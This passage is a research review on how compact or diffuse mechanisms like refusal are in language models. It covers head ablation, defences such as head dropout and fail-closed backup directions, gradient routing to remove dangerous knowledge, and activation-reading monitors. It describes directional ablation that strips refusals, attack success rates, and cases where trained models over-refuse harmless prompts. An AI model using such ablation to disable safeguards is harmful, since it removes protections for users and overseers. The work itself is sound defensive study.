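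The toy models are also about storing features, but a mechanism has to compute with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on how much width each task requires. A single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features. A method that exploits how few features are active can work with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Probes and directional ablation are linear, while the model's own MLP blocks are not, so later layers might use a feature that a researcher can't cleanly isolate. For some families of logical tasks, a network that computes the answers needs more width than a layer that only stores them.

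Older work on fine-tuning suggests that larger models need fewer independent adjustments. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted the weights to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model, $P$ is a fixed random projection and training changes only the short vector $z$. With 200 numbers in $z$, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. After the same number of pretraining updates, larger models tended to need a shorter $z$. But the random projection spreads each of those numbers across the model's weights, so a short $z$ doesn't mean that few heads or directions carry the behaviour.

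### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at each position it can attend to. The comparison determines how much of each position's value vector the head copies. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a key-value head. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two key-value heads in each layer, so six query heads share each key-value head.

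Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. For each one, Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many had to go before 80% of an ability was lost:

| Model | Naming the recipient | Repeating a sequence | Facts this model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
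|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 (ability absent) | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. The proposed explanation is that shared keys and values create a bottleneck. If so, large commercial models might be easier to study than researchers expect, because most use grouped-query attention or something similar.

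The evidence that the two model families differ is stronger than the evidence for what causes the difference. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 had different training data, tokenisers and training recipes. The prompts in the test of facts also differed, since Pythia had to complete a sentence and Qwen2.5 had to answer a question. So did the set of facts that every model in the family could recall, which contained 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

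Isolating the effect of attention design would require models trained identically with and without grouped queries, and nobody seems to have published that comparison for circuits. Researchers could instead convert a standard model to grouped-query attention with some further training, which would take less compute. They could count the heads in the circuit before and after, and compare the result with a model that had the same further training but kept its original attention.

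The head counts for the two families also measure different things, because removing a head in Qwen2.5 disables its key-value head and every query head in the group. One removal in Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore disables six query heads. Pythia-1.4B needed two removals on the task of naming the recipient, so it is the more compact model there when query heads are counted. On repeated sequences, the six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disable up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 removed in Pythia-1.4B. The gap on facts is the only one too large to be explained by this difference in counting.

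Even that gap depends on which questions are asked. For Pythia-6.9B, the count was 4 on the 357 facts that this model knew and 93 on the 84 easier facts that all the Pythia models knew. Venkatesh takes this as a sign that standard attention produces unstable circuits. But changing the questions changed this model's count by a factor of about 23, so comparing families on different facts is risky. The count for Qwen2.5-0.5B is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives eight removals and its table gives one.

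### The trouble with the first layer

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the decisive head for both facts and recipients was in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing a head there may stop the model from processing the question properly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing one head disables half the layer's attention. Venkatesh's controls removed heads from other layers, so they can't rule out such general damage.

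Other experiments suggest that such damage is common. In an eight-layer model with 51 million parameters, Xu found that removing all 16 heads in layer 0 raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96. A companion study, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), tested whether models could continue ordered sequences such as days of the week. In OLMo 1B, removing five specially chosen layer-0 heads cut accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing five random heads from the same layer cut it by an average of 57.5. Most of the drop was therefore not specific to the chosen heads.

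General damage can't account for all of Venkatesh's results, because the decisive head for naming the recipient in Qwen2.5-0.5B was in the last layer, and the strongest induction heads in the larger Qwen2.5 models were in the middle or later layers. But the recipient test has another weakness. It measured the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, and this difference was only 0.41 in Pythia-1.4B before any heads were removed, compared with 4.00 for the smaller Pythia 1B in Xu's version of the task. Venkatesh's prompts seem to have produced a much weaker preference for the right name, which removing a few heads could more easily eliminate.

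Venkatesh tested only one pretraining run of each model, so the random seed could also explain some of the differences between them. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model with six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in the text. Each run had four to six candidate attention heads for this task. In one run they were all in layer 0, and in the other five they were in the last three layers. Evidently, models with the same design can form a circuit at opposite ends of the network.

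### Three heads or twenty-two?

Xu's results for induction also seem to contradict Venkatesh's claim that standard attention produces diffuse circuits. In models that use standard attention, Xu found that small groups of heads were enough to explain the ability to continue repeated sequences:

| Model | Heads in the induction circuit | Heads in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 3 to 6 | 144 |
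| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 256 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study scored the ability. Xu counted how often the correct token was the model's top prediction. This happened in only 4.05% of the test sequences for Pythia 1B, so an 80% drop meant falling below 0.81%. Venkatesh measured how much lower the model's loss was than that of random guessing. The difference was 5.8 nats for Pythia-1.4B, so an 80% drop meant a reduction of about 4.7 nats.

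Xu's accuracy test is much easier to fail than Venkatesh's test of the added score. Suppose induction heads add 6 to the correct token's score, and the token needs 5.9 to become the first choice. Removing heads that supply 0.5 would cut accuracy to zero but leave 92% of the added score. The circuit would consist of those few heads by Xu's measure, although most of it would remain by Venkatesh's.

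Xu's count also depends on how strongly a head must attend to the right place to be counted. In Pythia 1B, removing three heads eliminated 94% of the correct answers, removing six eliminated 99%, and removing 11 eliminated all of them. The baseline accuracy of 4.05% was unstable. Removing one random set of heads from the same layers raised it to 36.05%, while eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%. Other heads must have been suppressing an ability that the model largely had, so a low starting score does not mean that little induction was taking place.

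The two studies agree better on how circuit size changes with model size. Larger models may have slightly larger circuits, but these make up a smaller share of their heads. In Venkatesh's Pythia models, the circuit for repeated sequences grew from 22 to 28 heads between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, while the total number of heads rose from 384 to 1,024, so the circuit's share fell from 5.7% to 2.7%. Xu likewise found that induction circuits did not grow in proportion to the number of heads.

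### What extra heads do

If bigger models have more heads than they need for a task, the spare heads could act as backups or do nothing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how the number of heads affects what a network learns. In its simplest task, a one-layer transformer was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit depended on three particular earlier bits, and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. The network could solve this only by learning which three bits to attend to.

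Baherwani and colleagues found that more attention heads consistently lowered the final loss, even when they kept the total width at 128 and divided it among more heads. A network with 128 one-dimensional heads still solved the task. On a second task, which also required the network to work out a rule from context, performance fell when the heads became too small. The researchers suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern, so more heads improve the odds that one will find it.

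Attention heads do not learn independently. Once one head has found a pattern and the loss has fallen, training puts less pressure on the others to find it. If heads did learn independently and each had a 5% chance of finding the pattern, at least one would find it 34% of the time in a model with eight heads and 96% of the time in a model with 64. The expected number of heads that find it would rise from 0.4 to 3.2. Larger models would then learn abilities more reliably and have more backups for them, which would make their mechanisms more diffuse.

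Evidence from real language models fits part of this account. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten pretraining seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. All ten models at both 160 and 410 million parameters learned to continue a particular repeated sequence, but some of the smaller models never did. They also took attention patterns from a checkpoint just after a model had acquired an ability and copied them into the checkpoint just before. Copying patterns for more heads, up to 16, made the correct answer more likely, so the ability depended on several heads from the start. These models differ in depth as well as in width and number of heads.

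Extra attention heads can also go unused. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trained small transformers to fit a line to examples in their input. Models with several heads all computed nearly the same function, regardless of the number of heads, and did better than models with one. Some heads worked in groups with opposite signs, but others had weights close to zero, so fewer heads took part in the computation than the architecture contained.

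Depth seems to matter more than the number of attention heads in determining which rule a small network learns. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 transformers with one, two or three layers to classify sequences of symbols and tested them on unfamiliar sequences. The number of heads had no significant effect on accuracy at any depth. One-layer models mostly learned to check whether two symbols occurred equally often, while two-layer models were the most likely to check whether the symbols were properly nested. Three-layer models varied more.

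### Four tasks in three models

Comparing several tasks shows whether compactness is a stable property of a model. In the companion study, Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE on four tasks. OLMo and OLMoE have similar designs and training data, but OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 alternative MLP blocks and uses eight of them for each token. Xu selected small groups of heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and recorded the change in accuracy. The table gives the most important group for each task, with the change in percentage points:

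| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient of a gift | Previous-token heads (−82) | Heads attending to the giver (−32) | Heads attending to the recipient (−18) |
| Completing a range of years | Heads attending to the start year (−69) | Heads attending to the start year (−1) | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Continuing an ordered sequence | Heads selected for attending to the latest item (−38) | Heads attending to the latest item (−81, all in layer 0) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
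| Recalling who lives in which city | Mostly induction heads (−16) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

The models clearly differ on the first three tasks, even though all of them can do every task to some extent. On the last task, OLMo and OLMoE look similar, so Xu slightly overstates the result in concluding that no two of the 12 combinations rely on the same kind of head to a comparable degree.

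No model had the most compact circuit on every task, which is a problem for any claim that an architecture makes circuits compact in general. Removing five heads from Pythia eliminated most of its ability to complete a range of years, while removing the corresponding five from OLMo hardly affected its accuracy. OLMo's preference for correct years did weaken substantially, so those heads contributed to the answer but weren't decisive.

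Attention patterns could also be misleading. When Xu removed the five Pythia heads that seemed most relevant to recalling who lives where, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five mainly attended to the first token in the text, and their output had interfered with the task. The number in the table comes from a second selection that excluded such heads.

OLMoE relied most on previous-token heads in three of the four tasks, and Xu suggests that other mixture-of-experts models may do the same. Comparing OLMoE with OLMo comes closer to isolating a design choice than comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5. But it involves only one pretraining run of each model, and Xu's six-seed experiment showed how much a circuit can differ between runs.

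### Do these results carry over to fine-tuned behaviour?

None of these experiments measured a behaviour that fine-tuning had added, and no study seems to have tested how changing width alone affects how compact such a behaviour is. Comparisons of refusal across existing models suggest that size is a poor guide to compactness. Arditi and colleagues' edit removed most refusals from Qwen 72B but few from the similarly sized Llama-2 70B under its default system prompt.

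Refusal also doesn't show the single-head bottleneck that Venkatesh found for facts. All three models in Frank's main analyses use grouped-query attention. Removing the gate alone hardly affected refusals in Phi-4-mini, and removing every group of heads that Frank identified hardly affected them in Gemma-2-2B. Frank removed query heads, so removing the keys and values they share might have a larger effect. The three models that Nguyen and colleagues trained to refuse also use grouped-query attention, yet the components with the largest effects differed from model to model.

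*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), the broadest comparison of architectures under fine-tuning, measures where in the network internal states change. It covers 240 fine-tunes of 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using general objectives such as next-token prediction. Under ordinary training, later layers changed more than earlier ones in 189 of 190 runs. The architecture was the main factor in how strongly the change was concentrated at the end of the network. The final layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 medium.

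Size mattered much less. Among OPT models fine-tuned on next-token prediction, the rate at which change increased with depth stayed between 0.179 and 0.219, although the largest model had 53 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Later layers might change more simply because they receive larger updates. Billa tested this by rescaling the updates after every step so that each layer's weights changed by the same proportion. The result depended on how the model combines attention with its MLP blocks. In a sequential design, such as GPT-2's, the MLP block reads the residual stream after attention has added to it. In a parallel design, such as Pythia's, both read the same state:

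$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

With equal updates, the late-layer pattern remained in 10 of 12 tests of small sequential models but clearly in only 2 of 8 tests of small parallel ones. For next-token prediction, the slope rose from 0.513 to 0.605 in GPT-2 medium and fell from 0.131 to zero in Pythia-160M. The difference was smaller in models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, where both designs kept the pattern for next-token prediction. An effect of architecture in a small model may therefore disappear in a larger one.

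Pythia also differs from Qwen2.5 in using parallel rather than sequential blocks, so Venkatesh's comparison varied more of the architecture than just attention. We can't tell from Billa's measurements whether either design makes a fine-tuned behaviour easier to switch off, because a change confined to the last layer could lie along one direction or hundreds.

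## Can developers choose the mechanism, and which kind is safer?

Neither the architecture nor the loss reliably predicts how easily someone could switch off a behaviour. Developers can influence this more directly by controlling which parts of the network take part in training.

Whether developers should make a mechanism compact or diffuse depends on the behaviour. A compact mechanism takes fewer experiments to find, and a developer can correct it with a single edit, for example when a model refuses too many harmless requests. But someone else could use a similar edit to remove refusal. A diffuse mechanism is harder to edit this way and may survive later fine-tuning that damages part of it. Its mistakes are also harder to repair, which is one part of the three-way trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues describe. It therefore makes sense to use diffuse mechanisms for behaviour that the model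 should keep, such as refusal, and compact ones for whatever a developer may want to remove, such as knowledge of dangerous biology.

Spreading a mechanism across several directions protects it only if their total is far enough above the threshold to survive losing some of them. Model B, the earlier example with five directions, stopped refusing some prompts after losing one direction because its total had been only just above the threshold of 5. If each direction supplied 6, any one would be enough. If each then failed independently 10% of the time, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 cases. In practice they would fail together more often, because an attack that weakens one direction often weakens others too.

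### Dropout over attention heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* proposes a simple way to spread refusal across more attention heads. The researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each model's own answers to 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. When training on harmful instructions, they turned off each head with 50% probability and doubled the output of the rest, which keeps the expected total output the same. They left all the heads on for harmless instructions.

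Suppose again that refusal requires a total above 5. If one head supplies 10, the total is zero in half of the training passes, and the loss on those passes is high. If 20 heads supply 0.5 each, the total stays above 5 in 98% of passes. Training should therefore favour spreading the work over many heads.

The method seems to have had this effect. When the researchers removed the most important heads, harmful answers increased much more slowly in the fine-tuned models than in the original models. Under four automated attacks, the original models gave harmful answers 38 to 100% of the time. After fine-tuning, three of the models did so at most 2% of the time, though the fourth, Qwen2-7B, reached 21% under one attack. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most 1.2 points, and the models refused harmless but suspicious-looking requests about as often as before.

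The main comparison is with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on the same refusals without dropout, so some of the improvement may come from the extra refusal training. The head-removal test is also flawed because a judge that looks only for harmful content would count vague non-answers as safe. The original Qwen-7B gave such non-answers to 46% of harmful prompts after losing 200 heads.

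Dropout over heads also doesn't require the heads to write along different directions, so ablating a single shared direction could still remove every refusal.

### Training backup directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* addresses that problem. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it denies access when part of it breaks. Coalson and Hong, who wrote the paper, try to give refusal this property by training new refusal directions in turn:

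1. Search by gradient descent for a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the directions already found, and calculate perpendicular unit vectors that span them all. These are the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts while removing all of these directions from every internal state: $h_{\text{new}} = h - QQ^\top h$.
4. In the same training steps, penalise the model for departing from its original predictions on 4,700 harmless prompts, without any ablation.
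5. Repeat for ten rounds, and keep the checkpoint that best resists attacks on a separate set of prompts.

The directions from earlier rounds are unavailable in step 3, so the model can lower its loss only by finding another way to refuse.

Many of the added directions still worked at the end of training. Coalson and Hong added each of the ten directions to the finished model's internal state and measured how often it still answered harmless requests:

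| Model | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Directions that cut it below 10% | Directions more active on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4 | 2 | 7 |

But directions that can cause refusal may not be backups for one another. Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama-3-8B while ablating only the newest direction in each round. Five of its directions cut compliance below 80% too. When they ablated all ten, though, harmful requests succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 1% for the full method.

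The 1% result makes the defense look somewhat stronger than it is, because ablating those ten directions largely repeats the training conditions. A fairer test is to search for a new refusal direction in the finished model and ablate that. Coalson and Hong did this in four models with two search methods. On average, harmful requests succeeded 0 to 8.5% of the time, compared with 52 to 92.5% in the original models. The worst single result was 17%, in Llama-3-8B. These tests ablated one direction at a time, so they don't show how many newly found directions someone would have to ablate.

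It also isn't clear what makes Llama-3-8B refuse after all ten directions are removed. The last five were barely active on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may produce nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions can't find. This makes refusal harder to disable, but an auditor can't fully inspect it and a developer may not know where to correct it.

Fail-closed training reduced the average attack success rate from 28.4% to 1.6% across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of attack. The best competing method, which trains models to refuse while an adversary disturbs their internal states, reached 2.1%, and the difference could be due to chance. The competing method requires about 11 forward and backward passes for each weight update, compared with about two for fail-closed training.

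The main drawback of fail-closed training is excessive refusal. The original models complied with about 95% of harmless test prompts, and the trained ones with 88.5%. Most of the decline came from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B answered all 50 of these before training and 76% afterward. Average accuracy on general tests fell by only half a point. Protection was also uneven, as one class of attack, which acts on the model's answer instead of its prompt, still succeeded more than 80% of the time against Llama-3-8B.

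In two models, the method worked about as well with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, so low-rank updates are enough to produce a diffuse mechanism. Varying how the training refusals begin might give some of the same protection with less effort, though Labunets tested this in only one small model.

### Concentrating knowledge so that it can be removed

The opposite approach is to concentrate what the model learns about a subject in a known part of the network and delete that part later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general method for this, in which the developer decides which weights each training example may update. If text about virology updates only a reserved block of weights, deleting the block should remove most of what the model learned from that text.

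Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to isolate its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units. Articles labelled as biology updated only these weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated all the weights as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

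They then fine-tuned the model on biology to see how quickly it would recover. It took 350 steps to match an ordinary model, the same number as a model that had never trained on articles about biology or three neighbouring fields. A model whose biology knowledge they had suppressed after training recovered in 50 steps. Selective masking made general training about 5 to 6% less efficient.

The method also tolerates missing labels. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues isolated Spanish in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. Those 144 million tokens improved the rest of the network's Spanish only as much as 965,000 tokens would in ordinary training, which is less than 1% as many. Once the reserved weights can predict Spanish, further Spanish text mostly updates those weights.

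In the largest test so far, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) added small removable MLP modules to models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updated that subject's module, and in the 800-million-parameter model it also updated the shared weights about half the time. A developer could then switch on different modules for different users of the same model. Training separate models on filtered data for the five combinations they tested would have required five times as much compute.

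Roland and colleagues measured removal by finding what fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the model with the module removed. A score of 1 means that removing the module had no effect. When only half of the data was labelled, the removed subjects scored 0.60, compared with 0.85 for a model trained without the labelled text. A score of 0.60 is well above zero, but some of the remaining ability is probably general knowledge of language. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened in larger models. Separate LoRA adapters did about as well as the modules when only one was active, but worse when several were.

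These experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would preserve the separation. Fine-tuning could create new connections between the shared weights and a module, and removing the module would then also damage unrelated behaviour.

A character trait is harder to isolate than a subject because developers would need to label the text that teaches the trait. However, Cloud and colleagues separated the modules responsible for different behaviours in a reinforcement learner, so the idea isn't limited to factual knowledge. In the closest experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers intervened on a persona that already existed. Nadaf found that ablating the persona during training worked, but Drake and Eberstadt found that steering away from it during training backfired.

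### Making every circuit small

Developers could also make all of a model's mechanisms more compact, without choosing a subject in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and the model can't easily spread a concept over many of them.

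Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

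Gao and colleagues understood another circuit well enough to predict a mistake. This circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did choose the wrong closing brackets for long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable function on their own, which isn't true of ordinary models.

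Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have also struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, they have begun training sparse models to imitate the internal states of existing ordinary models, but the results are preliminary. The tasks they tested are also much simpler than refusal, so the experiments can't show how compact refusal would be in a sparse model.

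### Do directions carry over between models?

Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a probe or an edit is more useful if it also works on the next model. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes on nine open models from five developers to distinguish questions about subjects censored by the Chinese government from matched neutral questions, and every probe was 100% accurate.

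That figure is weak evidence about the models, because probes that distinguished food from technology also scored 100%, and so did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 examples and thousands of dimensions, a classifier can separate almost any two groups. Testing the probes on a subject they had not been trained on gives better evidence. At each model's best layer, accuracy was 94 to 100% in the eight models tested this way, while shuffled labels gave about 50%. The models therefore represent political sensitivity in a general way.

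Models differ in how they use that information. Frank removed the sensitivity direction in four models and concluded that three of them then answered accurately. None of the three substituted a wrong event, but the improvement was small. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four.

In Qwen3-8B, removing the direction produced false answers. The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen Square, for example. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date and 1% were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing facts about the events along the same direction as their sensitivity.

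The strength of the intervention may also have contributed. Frank used

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,\hat r\,(\hat r^\top h),$$

where $\alpha = 1$ is ordinary ablation. The Qwen experiments used values from 2 to 20. At $\alpha = 8$, the state's component along the direction becomes −7 times its original size, so the intervention reverses and amplifies the signal instead of just removing it. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because the same range of strengths along a refusal direction produced no wrong events. But repeating the test at $\alpha = 1$ would show whether plain ablation also makes the model give false answers.

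Frank also applied Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4-9B, where it reduced refusals only from five to four out of 48. Its cosine similarity with GLM's own direction was 0.004. This is a weak test because GLM refused so rarely. Separately pretrained models also don't share coordinates. A developer shouldn't expect to copy a direction from one model family to another, but the result doesn't show that the families censor in different ways.

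An edit works in a new model only if that model uses the direction in the same way, so matching the coordinates first, as Bakker and Louizos did for probes, is not enough. Frank could not have predicted from matching alone that an edit that was harmless in three models would make a fourth give false answers.

Even within one model, a direction depends on the prompts used to calculate it. In Yi-1.5-9B, the political and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.83 when Frank calculated the refusal direction from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs.

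### Monitors that read activations

Compactness matters less for monitoring a mechanism than for editing it, because a probe only has to detect that the mechanism is active and can combine signals from many directions. Redundancy may even help monitoring. In the Llama-3-8B model with backup directions, attacks weakened the first five directions by 10 to 58%, so a monitor that read all five would probably miss less than one that read only the most suppressed direction.

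*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift of this kind at Anthropic. Its interpretability team used to focus on explaining models' mechanisms completely, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read activations. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning could miss more.

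Some of Anthropic's production monitors are based on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* show why reliability is hard to establish. One copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Nobody knows the correct description, so researchers judge it by how accurate the reconstruction is. The method helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages. But an accurate reconstruction shows only that the description preserved information, not that the model used that information to choose its answer.

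### What to check before reusing a probe or an edit

Duan found that LoRA-type fine-tuning often makes old probes much less accurate, so a developer should test a probe or an edit again after retraining the model. The following checks need only the new model, some labelled prompts and a modest amount of compute:

1. Check where the new model came from. If it is a fine-tune of the same pretrained weights, the old direction may still fit. If someone pretrained it separately, calculate a new direction or match the coordinates first.
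2. Test the probe on the new model's activations, including subjects that were not in the probe's training data. Compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels.
3. Check whether only the threshold needs to change. Suppose harmless prompts used to score 0 and harmful ones 10, with an alarm at 5. If retraining adds 6 to every score, the probe will flag every harmless prompt, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Moving the alarm to 11 fixes it.
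4. Calculate a new direction from the same prompts, using at least 60 to 90 pairs. Then ablate the old direction, the new one and a random one in separate tests, and compare how much of the behaviour remains. If the new direction works much better than the old one, replace the old one. If neither works, the mechanism may have become more diffuse, or the search may have missed the right direction.
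5. Read the edited model's answers instead of only counting refusals. A count would have missed Qwen3-8B's false answers. It would also have missed the censorship in two newer Qwen models, which refused none of Frank's 16 Chinese-language questions but got the highest possible score for propaganda from an AI judge.
6. Repeat the tests of harmless requests and general knowledge, since an edit that had few side effects in the old model may have more in the new one.
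7. Run all of these checks on the exact checkpoint that will go into use. In Labunets' experiments, the effect of ablating a direction rose and fell within a single fine-tuning run.
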